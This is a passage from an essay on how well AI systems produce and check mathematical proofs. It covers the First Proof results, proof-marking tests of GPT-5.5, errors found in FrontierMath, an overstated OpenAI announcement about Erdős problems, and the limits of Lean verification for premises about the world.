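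In a later round, at least one AI system gave an essentially correct answer to "six to seven" of ten problems, according to Scientific American. The systems also produced a great deal of nonsense, which people had to work hard to sort through. Journal editors have the same difficulty, and they don't know the problem in advance. They complain of a flood of plausible AI-written papers with errors that mathematicians struggle to detect, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Currier (2026).

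First Proof measured how well AI systems prove theorems, not how often a reader can find the first wrong step. The proof-marking tests by Kong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are better evidence on that. GPT-5.5 correctly explained the error in only a little over half of the invalid proofs that Kong and colleagues gave it.

Suppose 37 of the 216 results without Lean proofs are wrong, as in the earlier example, and GPT-5.5 does as well on the 216 as it did in Kong and colleagues' test. It would reject 27 of the 37 but correctly explain the error in only about 20. It would also reject about 36 of the 179 sound results. A mathematician who received these 63 rejections would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms, and the other ten wrong results would not be among them. GPT-5.5 might do worse on research papers, which are often longer and rely on specialized results.

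When Lee asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October results, its answer was that at least one of the best-known ones was "a serious hallucination". A verdict that doesn't identify a false step is hard to use, because a mathematician can't tell whether the model found an error or rejected the result only because it was surprising.

Experts also make mistakes when they write tests for AI. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians write for AI systems, with answers that a computer can check. In June 2026 its publisher, the research institute Epoch AI, released a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a question or its official answer can make a correct solution look wrong, and someone who then looks for the flaw only in the AI's reasoning won't find it.

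### Premises that no program can verify

A formal proof also can't confirm what a company says about the history of a result. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had taken the list from Thomas Bloom's website, where "open" means that Bloom personally doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. Checking those solutions in Lean wouldn't have shown that other people had published them first.

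A similar dispute followed OpenAI's work on soficity, a question about approximating infinite groups with finite ones. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers, which OpenAI seemed to overlook in its first press release, showed people had not been stuck on the problem. Two mathematicians have also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its Navier–Stokes work, which OpenAI denies. Settling that accusation would require records of what the company and its model had access to.

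Yang–Mills theory shows the difference between a mathematical claim and a physical one. If OpenAI's proof is right, the theory is mathematically sound. Physicists believe it describes real particles because its predictions match their measurements, and a proof can't replace those measurements.

Plans and forecasts depend even more on facts outside the proof. Suppose an electricity company predicts that demand will grow by 7% a year and concludes that it will more than double in 11 years. Lean can confirm that 1.07^11 is greater than 2, but not that demand will grow by 7% a year. At 5%, doubling would take 15 years. If the company writes its growth rate into the theorem as a condition, the theorem will be true even if the forecast is wrong.

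Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and 20 of them are claims about the world. A proof checker can remove the doubt about the other 80, which raises the chance that the whole argument is right from 37% to about 82%. To raise it further, people have to investigate the remaining 20 claims, and an author who wants to hide a flaw from the proof checker has a strong reason to put it in one of them.
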